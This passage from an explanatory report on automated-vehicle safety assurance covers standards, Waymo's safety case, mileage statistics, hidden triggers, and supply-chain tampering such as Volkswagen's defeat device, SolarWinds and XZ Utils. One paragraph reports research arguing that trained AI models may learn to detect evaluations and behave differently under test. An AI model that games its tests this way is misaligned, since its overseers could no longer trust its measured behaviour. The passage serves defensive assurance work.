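| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | Safety cases for products that work without human supervision | Leaves most security matters to other standards |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), concentrates on machine learning. It describes properties of a model that can support a claim of safety, and it also covers the data. For a pedestrian detector, developers might set a maximum share of missed pedestrians at each distance and in each kind of light. They would then check that the training data included children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothes, and test the model on pictures not used in training.

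ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers the whole automated driving system and what the developer does after the cars go into service. Its exemption for systems that were on the road or in development before April 2025 is broad, because it includes those of Waymo and several other companies. Neither ISO/TS 5083 nor ISO/PAS 8800 is a full international standard, and both are likely to change soon. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

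UL 4600 comes from an American standards organisation, and its latest edition added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard gives developers long lists of topics to consider, but its scope statement describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Little of the standard concerns deliberate attack, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* shows. The standard requires a security plan but doesn't give the details, so developers usually turn to the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 for those.

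### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case connects a general claim, such as "this car is safe enough to carry passengers in Phoenix", to specific test results. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) divides a safety case into requirements, arguments and evidence. Many developers draw the case as a tree in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and each branch ends in evidence.

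*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), from the Technical University of Braunschweig, lists what a safety case should argue. For stop signs, the developer would have to show that the car detects them and stops, that a competent team built and tested it by a sound process, and that it meets the relevant laws and standards. The developer must also describe the assumed roads and weather. The developer should also give reasons to believe the argument, such as that the test pictures were separate from the training pictures.

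Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a safety case works in practice, but not the case itself. Favarò and Fraade-Blanar's team calls the account a methods paper rather than a results paper. The case's top-level goal is no unreasonable risk. Three groups of hazards sit below that goal: those in the car's architecture (a blind spot between sensors), in its driving behaviour (passing too close to a cyclist) and in the service around it (an intruder getting into the vehicle).

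*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo's reviewers apply to each new release. Nine of them follow.

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design limits and misuse, with their probability and worst plausible harm |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
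| Verification | Whether each requirement passed its tests, and the risk from any that did not |
| Collision avoidance | How the software handles conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations |
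| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |

A missed stop sign could count under several of these criteria: as a failed requirement, a violation of a road rule and, if a cyclist were crossing, a danger to a vulnerable road user. Waymo uses overlapping methods because it does not trust any single one to cover everything. It also does not combine the results into one number, so the final decision requires judgement. Favarò and Schnelle's team considers such a number impossible at present for a system with so many sources of harm.

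Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because the published material shows which questions Waymo asks but not which answers would stop a release. The approval paper leaves out Waymo's targets on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that companies had no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

Writers of safety cases are also tempted to collect only favourable evidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the accident, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. Waymo recognises the problem of bias and says that publishing its method helps to reduce it. The company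 also checks the credibility of both its arguments and its evidence. Publishing the method helps critics, but they would need the results to find out whether Waymo had left anything out.

### How many miles would be enough

The most obvious evidence is many miles driven without a serious crash. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles that would take.

Let F be the chance of a fatal event in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a developer needs enough miles that a car with rate F would get through them without a fatal event only 5% of the time:

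(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

If a system drives N miles with no fatal event, the 95% upper bound on its rate of fatal events is about 3/N, a result often called the rule of three. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a system's rate is no higher would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

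This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies and asks only whether the car is at least as good as the human average. The requirement is much smaller for common events and much larger for more precise claims:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
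| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The closer a car is to human performance, the more miles it takes to detect the difference. Demonstrating a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

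In 2016, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, far short of 275 million. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its safety data page. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so its fleet must have passed 275 million in early July.

That does not prove that Waymo's cars match human drivers on deaths, because the calculation applies only if there have been no fatal crashes. At least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a group of stopped vehicles, including a Waymo. In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the rider. Nothing in either account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but the company counts crashes regardless of fault in its own comparisons.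 With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the formula rises to about 6.3, and the required distance rises to about 580 million miles.

If crashes that the automated car did not cause are left out, the human figure must also leave out crashes that the human driver did not cause. The units also need to match. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a robotaxi fleet usually has only one vehicle in a crash. Waymo's data page therefore uses crashed vehicles per mile for both human drivers and its own fleet. The figure of 1.09 counts deaths, so it is only a rough benchmark for a fleet's fatal crashes.

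### What the calculation assumes

Every version of the calculation depends on future miles resembling those already driven. Waymo's miles come mainly from five warm urban areas, and the company advises against comparing them with a national average because crash rates vary so much from place to place. Its human benchmark excludes motorways. Neither the benchmark nor Waymo's own record includes much driving in snow, so a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safely the system would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

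The rule of three also treats each mile as independent, but cars that share software can fail together, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles without a crash and then have many in one afternoon. The rule of three is almost no help in predicting such an event.

Above all, the software must stay the same. Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven on many software releases. Suppose, for illustration, that a company replaces its software every eight weeks and drives 4 million miles a week. Each release then gets 32 million miles, and even if nobody dies, the upper bound on its death rate is about 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate.

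Developers reply that most of a new release carries over from the old one, and that they can run both versions through the same simulated situations to look for anything that has become worse. Waymo's criteria include such a comparison of predicted crashes. The reply is reasonable for small changes, but Waymo's tests before release did not prevent the school-bus fault of August 2025. Miles driven on the old software should count as some evidence about the new version, and how much depends on how well the comparison tests cover the behaviour that changed.

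### How simulation and scenarios reduce the mileage

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot simply "drive their way to safety" and called for other methods, including simulation and scenario tests. Developers can also reduce the miles needed by measuring events that are more common than deaths. Waymo has driven far enough to compare injuries, and now reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from its benchmark. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but this is not certain, because an automated car may have a different mix of crashes from a human driver, with fewer small mistakes but an occasional very bad one.

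Another way is to skip the uneventful miles. Most driving presents no danger, so engineers simulate the dangerous moments directly and then correct for how rare they are:

crash rate per mile = (scenarios per mile) × (share of scenarios that end in a crash)

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. Engineers simulate 200,000 such cut-ins with different speeds, gaps and road surfaces, and 20 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is 1/10,000 × 20/200,000 per mile, or one crash per 100 million miles. A car would have to drive 2 billion miles to meet that many cut-ins. The engineers repeat this for each kind of scenario and add up the rates.

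Simulation can reduce the need for road testing only if its inputs are accurate. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common on real roads as they are in the simulation, the crashes they cause will be too. If the simulated radar works better in rain than the real one, the estimated crash rate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out crashes from any scenario that nobody included, however dangerous.

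When a test car comes close to a collision, Waymo's engineers can also use the recording to simulate what would have happened if the people involved had acted differently or if a safety driver had not stepped in. In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive human driver. In 2022, it reported a test on reconstructed fatal crashes in which the human model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. An alert driver is a tougher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. But the comparison was not independent, because Waymo built the human model and ran the simulations itself.

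A developer that chooses its own test scenarios can pass by choosing ones its car handles well, even without meaning to. Engineers tend to test for problems they have thought of, which are also the ones they have fixed. Companies can reduce this bias by drawing scenarios from police reports and recorded traffic, and by tracking how often their cars still encounter something new. An outside assessor could reduce it further by choosing the scenarios and keeping them secret until the test, but may also overlook some dangers.

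Driving results on public roads provide a check that does not depend on anyone's choice of scenarios. Favarò and Schnelle's team argues that results after deployment should confirm the predictions made before it. If a developer published its predicted crash rate before each release, outsiders could compare it with the actual rate. A close match over several releases would give good reason to trust the simulations for common crashes, but deaths would still be too rare to check this way for any single release.

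## Why can a system pass its tests and still contain a hidden feature?

Tests sample the situations that engineers devise or that traffic produces by chance. With enough driving, some car will probably meet the conditions that set off an ordinary defect, but someone who hides a feature can choose a trigger that no test will contain.

### A trigger that chance does not produce

Suppose a saboteur makes a car ignore stop signs when five ordinary things appear together at a junction, including a white van on the left and a cyclist in green. If each appears independently at 1 junction in 100, all five will appear together at 1 junction in 10 billion (100⁵). A car that passes one junction per mile would meet this trigger by accident about once in 10 billion miles, but the saboteur could stage it in an afternoon.

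Kalra and Paddock put the distance needed to match the human death rate at 275 million miles without a death. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once over that distance is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000,000)^275,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.0275) ≈ 2.7%

The cars would have to drive 30 billion miles to have a 95% chance of encountering the hidden feature's trigger, which would take Waymo's fleet about 144 years at 4 million miles a week.

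If the trigger is a date after testing ends, or a message that only the saboteur can send, testing has no chance of activating the hidden feature, however far the cars drive. Guessing the message is also impractical if it contains a secret 128-bit number, because trying every possible number at a million per second would take about 10²⁵ years.

The table shows how much a clean record should reassure an engineer. For each fault, she starts with a 1% probability that the software contains it, then sees 275 million miles without any sign of it. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability.

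| Fault | Chance that it appears in 275 million miles | Suspicion after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Defect that kills at the human rate (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 95% | 0.05% |
| Trigger met by accident once in 1 billion miles | 24% | 0.76% |
| Trigger met by accident once in 10 billion miles | 2.7% | 0.97% |
| Trigger withheld until the attack | 0% | 1% |

In the last row she has learned nothing, because she would have seen a clean record whether or not the feature was there.

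### What ordinary assurance takes for granted

The mileage calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Lorenzo Strigini writes in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A software update visibly violates this assumption. A hidden feature that activates on a set date also violates it, but the software file stays the same, so comparing the file before and after that date would show no difference.

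Engineers also rely on failures being independent. Suppose a radar and a camera each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times. If their failures are unrelated, both miss it once in 100 million times. A saboteur who can change both, or the code that compares their outputs, can make them fail together whenever the trigger appears.

The third assumption is that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. This is true of a worn cable, but software can respond to signs of a test. A driving system might detect a test from the map coordinates of the track, the shape of a dummy pedestrian, or the same scene appearing three times in a row. Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a large carmaker was willing to use signs of a test and could do so for years.

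### What Volkswagen's code watched for

Regulators measured a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver followed a published pattern of speeds called a test cycle. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) argues that using a single, precisely defined test made it trivial to program a car to detect the test and switch off its emission controls at all other times.

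Volkswagen had a commercial reason to do so. According to the facts it accepted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, its engineers could not build a diesel that met the stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides and still attracted enough buyers. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which puts more load on the particulate filter.

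Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out the detection method from the software of the engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine. The software assumed that a test was under way until something ruled it out:

1. When the engine started, the software checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and that the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres. Most ordinary drives meet these conditions too.
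2. From about May 2007, it also compared the distance driven with the time since the car first passed a set speed. For each known test cycle, it stored an upper and a lower limit on that distance.
3. If the distance went outside the limits for one cycle, the software ruled out that cycle for the rest of the drive. Once it had ruled out all of them, it switched to the settings for normal driving.
4. Some later versions added the steering wheel to the checks for certain cycles. Turning it more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for about a second ruled out those cycles, because nobody needs to steer on rollers.

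The American city cycle, for example, covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds, so a car that had gone 25 miles in that time could not be taking that test. The software stored five profiles in 2007, seven in 2009 and later ten. The result of the check affected one or two subsystems in 2005 and ten by 2009, including fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation.

The detection did not have to be perfect, because a car that wrongly detected a test during an ordinary drive only ran cleaner than it had to. General Motors had used a much cruder method in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the software switched to a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limits. The company paid an $11 million fine.

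### How long it passed, and what exposed it

In May 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues that the function, which came from Audi, was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in the American project. That November, the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand approved it anyway and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Volkswagen then sold about 585,000 diesel cars with such software in the United States between 2009 and 2015.

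In 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the hidden feature was malfunctioning and keeping the cars in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust than its designers had planned for. Two supervisors told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain this. The company then added the steering-wheel check so that the software would identify tests more reliably, and installed it in existing cars during maintenance. It told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

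A team at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on roads. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the team fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars in California. The cars had no fault codes. On five routes, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. On the state regulator's dynamometer, both emitted roughly half the limit or less. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two as Volkswagens.

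The third car met the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it exceeded the limit about tenfold. Even one of the Volkswagens stayed within the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on, so a short road test in those conditions could have missed the problem. The study was also small. According to slides by the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), the team proposed a budget of $193,662 and received about $69,387, and serendipity played "a major role".

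The measurements showed a gap but not its cause. California's regulator spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation, and the company falsely blamed causes such as driving patterns and technical problems. The regulator then threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, a Volkswagen employee told the regulator, against his supervisors' instructions, that the cars controlled their emissions differently on the dynamometer. On September 3, the company formally admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, the legal term for such a function.

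Emissions measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's cheating because its cars polluted during most ordinary driving and ran cleanly only in the test. A saboteur who wants to cause a crash would instead build a car that drives well nearly all the time and fails only when the trigger appears, so measuring it on public roads would give the same good results as measuring it on a test track.

### Why the makers' documents mattered

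Contag and colleagues had to find one small function in a large program without its source code. They used "function sheets", in which the supplier Bosch describes each block of the engine software in diagrams and text. Bosch does not publish these, but car enthusiasts who modify their engines trade them online. The sheets described a "customer-specific acoustic condition" and listed the subsystems that used it. The researchers could not be certain the documents were authentic, so they compared key parts with the code itself.

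They then built a program called CurveDiff to look for the same comparison of time and distance in other cars. They ran it on 963 software images, and it successfully analysed 924, taking under two minutes each on average. It found the device in 406 of them, and 333 of those had at least one test profile switched on.

CurveDiff could search quickly because its developers already knew what to look for. No such comparison was available for the software of a Fiat 500X. Contag and colleagues read its function sheet and found separate logic for a "homologation cycle" (an official approval test) and for "real driving". The approval-test logic could start cleaning the device that traps nitrogen oxides only during the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, about as long as a standard test. The researchers concluded that this was a defeat device. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had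 no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper appeared.

Documents also helped show intent. The engineer's 2006 email made it hard to present the function as a mistake. In 2015, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to three crimes, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine. A single saboteur might leave far less written evidence than a company that needed dozens of people to keep its secret.

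### Varying the test

Kirill Levchenko, one of the firmware researchers, said in a UC San Diego release, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." One remedy is to change the test slightly. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) builds on the expectation that a small departure from the official driving cycle should not make emissions jump. A tester can write this as a rule that if the speed stays within a set limit, κᵢ, of the standard cycle, emissions must stay within a set limit, κₒ, of the standard result.

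*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes such a test on a car. One altered driving cycle differed from the European standard cycle by less than 15 kilometres per hour, and nitrogen oxide emissions changed by about 24 milligrams per kilometre. Another differed by less than 14 kilometres per hour, but emissions were 3.24 times those on the standard cycle. A tester who ran only the first cycle would have seen no sign of a problem. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step road and laboratory method for the same purpose.

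Secret test scenarios would also be harder for an automated car's software to recognize as tests, especially if assessors varied the dummies and mixed recorded journeys with simulated ones. But secrecy does little to expose a hidden feature whose trigger is unrelated to testing, such as a secret message, because assessors still wouldn't know the message.

A trained model might also learn to tell tests from real use even if no one sabotaged it. In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) defines an AI defeat device by three elements: a way of distinguishing tests from real use, a concealed change in behaviour, and a better test score as a result. He argues that training alone can produce all three. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and its main evidence comes from language models. He cites a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at identifying evaluations (0.5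 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A driving model could plausibly learn to distinguish simulated images from real ones, but it would be a defeat device only if this also made it drive better in simulation.

### Tracing requirements and measuring coverage

In conventional code, reviewers can look for a hidden feature without triggering it. For example, two routine methods could reveal the few lines of code that delete stop signs in one district after a certain date.

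With *requirement tracing*, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. There is no requirement to make stop signs disappear, so the lines that do this have nothing to link back to. A reviewer who checks the links will want to know why those lines exist.

*Structural coverage* measures which parts of the code the tests have run, so it draws attention to code that ordinary driving never reaches. The simplest version counts lines, and a stricter one counts both outcomes of every decision. If all the tests use today's date, the lines that delete the signs never run, and the coverage tool reports them. The strictest common version is the condition-by-condition testing that ISO 26262 strongly recommends at level D. To meet it, a tester would have to set a late date and the right district, and would then see the signs vanish.

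Legitimate code can contain parts that tests rarely run, such as the response to a damaged sensor. Developers can exempt these parts from test requirements by giving a written reason, and a saboteur could do the same to hide a feature. Someone therefore has to read the exempted code and question the reason given.

A saboteur can avoid leaving unexecuted lines by putting the trigger in data. Suppose a table sets how certain the car must be before it reports a stop sign, with one value per district. The same lines run in every district, so coverage is complete after a single drive. A saboteur could raise one district's value so high that the car never reports a stop sign there, without adding any code. Volkswagen's device worked in much the same way. It used a standard routine for reading values off a curve, which appears throughout the engine software, and the stored numbers determined which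 test cycles it looked for. In 73 of the 406 images, the detection code was present but those numbers left every profile switched off.

The division of work made the emissions-test detection harder to notice. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that the carmakers wrote any of the code. Bosch wrote it, and the carmakers set the values it used. A reviewer who saw only the code would find a comparison with adjustable values, and one who saw only the values would find some curves. Code coverage checks would not have flagged the detection code as unused either, because official emissions tests would have run it every time.

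Requirement tracing fails if somebody writes a requirement for the hidden feature, because it shows only that somebody asked for a function, not that the request was legitimate. The "acoustic condition" had a name, a diagram and a place in the documentation, so a check for missing links could have passed it. Tracing would still have given an independent reviewer an obvious reason to ask why an acoustic function needed the distance driven and why it changed the exhaust.

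### Why neuron coverage is no substitute

These methods are much less useful for a trained model. A neural network runs nearly the same code for every picture, so a test with one photograph of an empty road can execute almost every line. The behaviour that matters comes from the weights, which nobody can trace to separate requirements.

Researchers have proposed *neuron coverage* as a replacement. It is the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test. But a backdoor can use neurons that ordinary images also activate. In the model that misclassifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign, ordinary stop signs activate the neurons that respond to red octagons, yellow vans activate those that respond to yellow, and real speed-limit signs activate those that lead to the speed-limit answer. The tests could therefore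 reach 100% neuron coverage without including a stop sign with the sticker.

Testing combinations of neurons would address the problem more directly, but there are too many to test. If each of 300 neurons is either active or inactive, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even counting only pairs, a network of 1 million neurons has about 500 billion.

A reviewer can also learn much less from an untested neuron than from an untested line of code. If a line deletes stop signs, she can read it and ask who wrote it. A neuron's weights are a list of numbers, and most neurons contribute to many kinds of behaviour. Removing one may damage the model's ordinary driving and leave the backdoor in place. Searching a trained model for a backdoor therefore requires methods that look directly for the trigger or its effects.

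## How does tampering get into ordinary code, and what keeps it out?

Even a car that drives with a trained model runs a lot of ordinary code, which starts the computers, reads the sensors and sends commands to the brakes. Many people can change that code before it reaches the car.

### From the programmer's desk to the car

A programmer updating the planning function that decides where a car should stop could add a harmful line, as Davis Lu did on Eaton's office network. So could a colleague with access to the same files.

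Her function also depends on code from outside the company. A supplier may deliver a sensor's software without the source code, so the carmaker can inspect little of it. Other parts are open source, so anyone can read and reuse them, and volunteers often maintain them. Telematics Wire's *Developing Secure Software for Autonomous Vehicles* cites Autoware, an open-source project for self-driving functions, as an example. Carmakers are likely to use more such code, since 31 automotive companies have joined a programme to develop it together, according to VDA's *Automotive innovation through open collaboration* (2026).

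A build server then uses a compiler to turn the source code into a program that the car's computer can run. At SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, attackers installed malware on the build server. During the build, the malware swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then put the original back. Programmers who looked at their code saw nothing wrong, and as many as 18,000 customers downloaded the compromised software. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network.

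The maker next puts the finished program on an update server. In 2018, attackers used servers belonging to the computer maker Asus to distribute an altered update tool with a genuine Asus signature. Kaspersky, which discovered the attack, found that the tool checked each computer's network address against a list of about 600 and attacked only the computers whose addresses were on it.

Finally, a workshop can install software through a cable. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, assume that a workshop has the car for hours or days, with suitable tools, while the owner has unlimited time. An owner who defeats a speed limiter or a safety monitor endangers other people too. Owners can also let in an attacker by accident. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) describes an app for the car's central screen with a covert backdoor,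 which an attacker might use to get through a weak gateway and reach the brakes or steering.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools that most Linux systems include, and one volunteer had maintained it since 2009. In October 2021, a newcomer using the name Jia Tan offered a small improvement. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, used the project's records to reconstruct what happened next. The newcomer corrected documentation, supplied translations and reviewed other people's code competently. In May and June 2022, other accounts, which the researchers think were probably fake, pressed the tired maintainer to accept more help. By the end of 2022, the newcomer had moved the project to the code-hosting site GitHub, controlled its account there and published their first release.

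The attack itself came in early 2024 and took only eight malicious changes:

1. The attacker hid the harmful program inside two test files. Compression tools need damaged and unusual files for testing, so unreadable data in that folder looked normal.
2. The attacker put a script that extracted the program into the release archive, which Linux distributions download, but not into the public code repository. The two often differ for innocent reasons, because packaging tools add files to the archive.
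3. The script acted only when someone was building a package for certain common kinds of Linux. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suggests that this was meant to hinder investigators.
4. On the finished system, the program replaced a function that OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to computers remotely, uses to check signatures. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands without logging in.

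OpenSSH does not itself use XZ Utils, but several Linux distributions had modified it to report to systemd, the program that starts services, and systemd used XZ Utils.

Only the attacker could produce the message that triggered the backdoor, so no ordinary test would have activated it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed its side effects. Remote logins on his test system were using too much processor time, with a failed login taking 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. The attacker had already published a second version intended to remove the memory errors.

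Freund announced the discovery on March 29, 2024, two years and five months after the newcomer's first contribution. The backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using it. It could have spread much further, because nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

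Carmakers cannot count on similar luck. The XZ backdoor was slow because it had to search the computer's memory for the function it was meant to replace. Someone who can edit the planning code directly needs only a line or two, which would add no measurable delay.

### Rating an attack instead of a failure

Security engineers rank such dangers by threat analysis. The car industry's standard for it is ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Slides by Eaton (2025) describe plans for a second edition with the same scope and structure. UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity also require a risk assessment.

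Hazard analysis under ISO 26262 can lead to a target rate for random hardware failures. An attack has no such rate, because the attacker chooses the moment and can keep trying. Engineers therefore rate its *feasibility*, or how easily someone could carry it out. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) avoids calling this a probability because it isn't calculated from statistics. Even an easy attack may never happen if nobody wants to carry it out.

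The safety and security analyses still overlap. In *SaSeVAL* (2021), safety experts compare the hazards on their list with the harms on the security team's list. A failure to brake for a stop sign, for example, should appear on both.

A malicious update to the planning software shows how a threat analysis works. The *asset*, or thing to protect, is the planning software, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it without permission. The *damage scenario* is that cars drive past stop signs and hit people. Engineers rate the impact of a damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, and this one is severe. The *threat scenario* is that someone makes the fleet install an altered version. An *attack path* is a series of steps that would achieve this.

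One of the standard's example methods gives each path points for five kinds of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
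| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact at these levels gives a risk of 5, 4, 3 or 2 respectively, where 5 is the highest. The points below are illustrative.

| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Risk |
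|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer adds the change and nobody checks it | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| The programmer must get the change past a reviewer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| Outsiders take over the update server and steal the signing key | 17 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| An outsider becomes maintainer of a library that the planner uses | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 2 |

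A threat scenario normally gets the rating of its easiest path. Without review, the risk of a malicious update is therefore 5. The engineers could accept that risk, share it (for example, through insurance), avoid it by dropping the feature, or reduce it. If they require a second person to review every change, the first path closes and the risk falls to 3.

These numbers depend heavily on judgement. Some analysts would give the programmer 0 points for knowledge, because she already has it. The path with a reviewer would then total 14, and the risk would be 4.

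The last row of the table is roughly what happened to XZ Utils, and its feasibility is rated very low under the method. Most of its points come from the time the attack takes, but a patient attacker, such as a government, may not mind waiting. Once the attacker has become a maintainer, the remaining work might take a month. The total then drops to 10 and the risk rises to 5, though the software has not changed. An analyst who takes this kind of attack seriously should therefore also rate the path as if the attacker were already a maintainer. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make it easier to build credibility through routine contributions, which would also reduce the time needed.

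### Two-person review

In *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) looked for countermeasures at each stage of the XZ attack. A carmaker can also examine its own software stage by stage, starting when a programmer writes the code.

With two-person review, the system that stores the code blocks a change until someone other than its author approves it. This is probably the best protection against an employee acting alone, especially if she cannot choose her reviewer. It fails if the reviewer is an accomplice, or trusts her and only glances at the change. The rule must cover stored values as well as code, since either can hide a feature.

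XZ Utils had only two active maintainers, and one of them was the attacker, who could publish a release alone. The extraction script was in the release archive but not in the repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed it. After the discovery, the original maintainer had to review almost three years of the attacker's changes.

Automated tools can help reviewers find ordinary mistakes. Telematics Wire describes static analysis, in which a program scans source code for problems such as memory errors and passwords written into the code. But a line that makes a vehicle ignore stop signs after a certain date can be valid code, so these tools may not report it.

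### Reproducible builds

Reviewers read source code, but the car runs the program compiled from it. A *reproducible build* lets anyone check that the program came from that source code. Two teams compile the code on separate computers and compare the resulting files bit by bit. If the files differ, something other than the source code has affected at least one of them.

Developers first have to remove harmless differences between builds, such as the dates and folder names that many build tools write into a program. The method then protects well against tampering on the build server. At SolarWinds, a second team that compiled the original source on a clean computer would have got a different file from the one the build server produced.

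Comparing independent builds would not have been enough to expose the backdoor in XZ Utils. Two people who built the package from the same release archive could both have got the backdoor, and their files would have matched. They would also have had to compare the archive with the repository and find the harmful script among the normal differences.

Another approach is to compare the new compiled program with the previous version. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tried this on the XZ Utils backdoor. Language models summarised the changes to the compiled library, then judged whether they were malicious. GPT-5 correctly judged them malicious, but the smaller GPT-5 mini called them benign when it worked from its own summaries. Both models came out more than a year after the attack became public, so they may have recognised it, and a new backdoor in a braking program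 would be a harder test.

### Thompson's compiler problem

Two teams can still get the same harmful file if they use the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how such a compiler could leave no trace in any source code:

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
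2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it puts both changes into the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, then deletes both changes from it.

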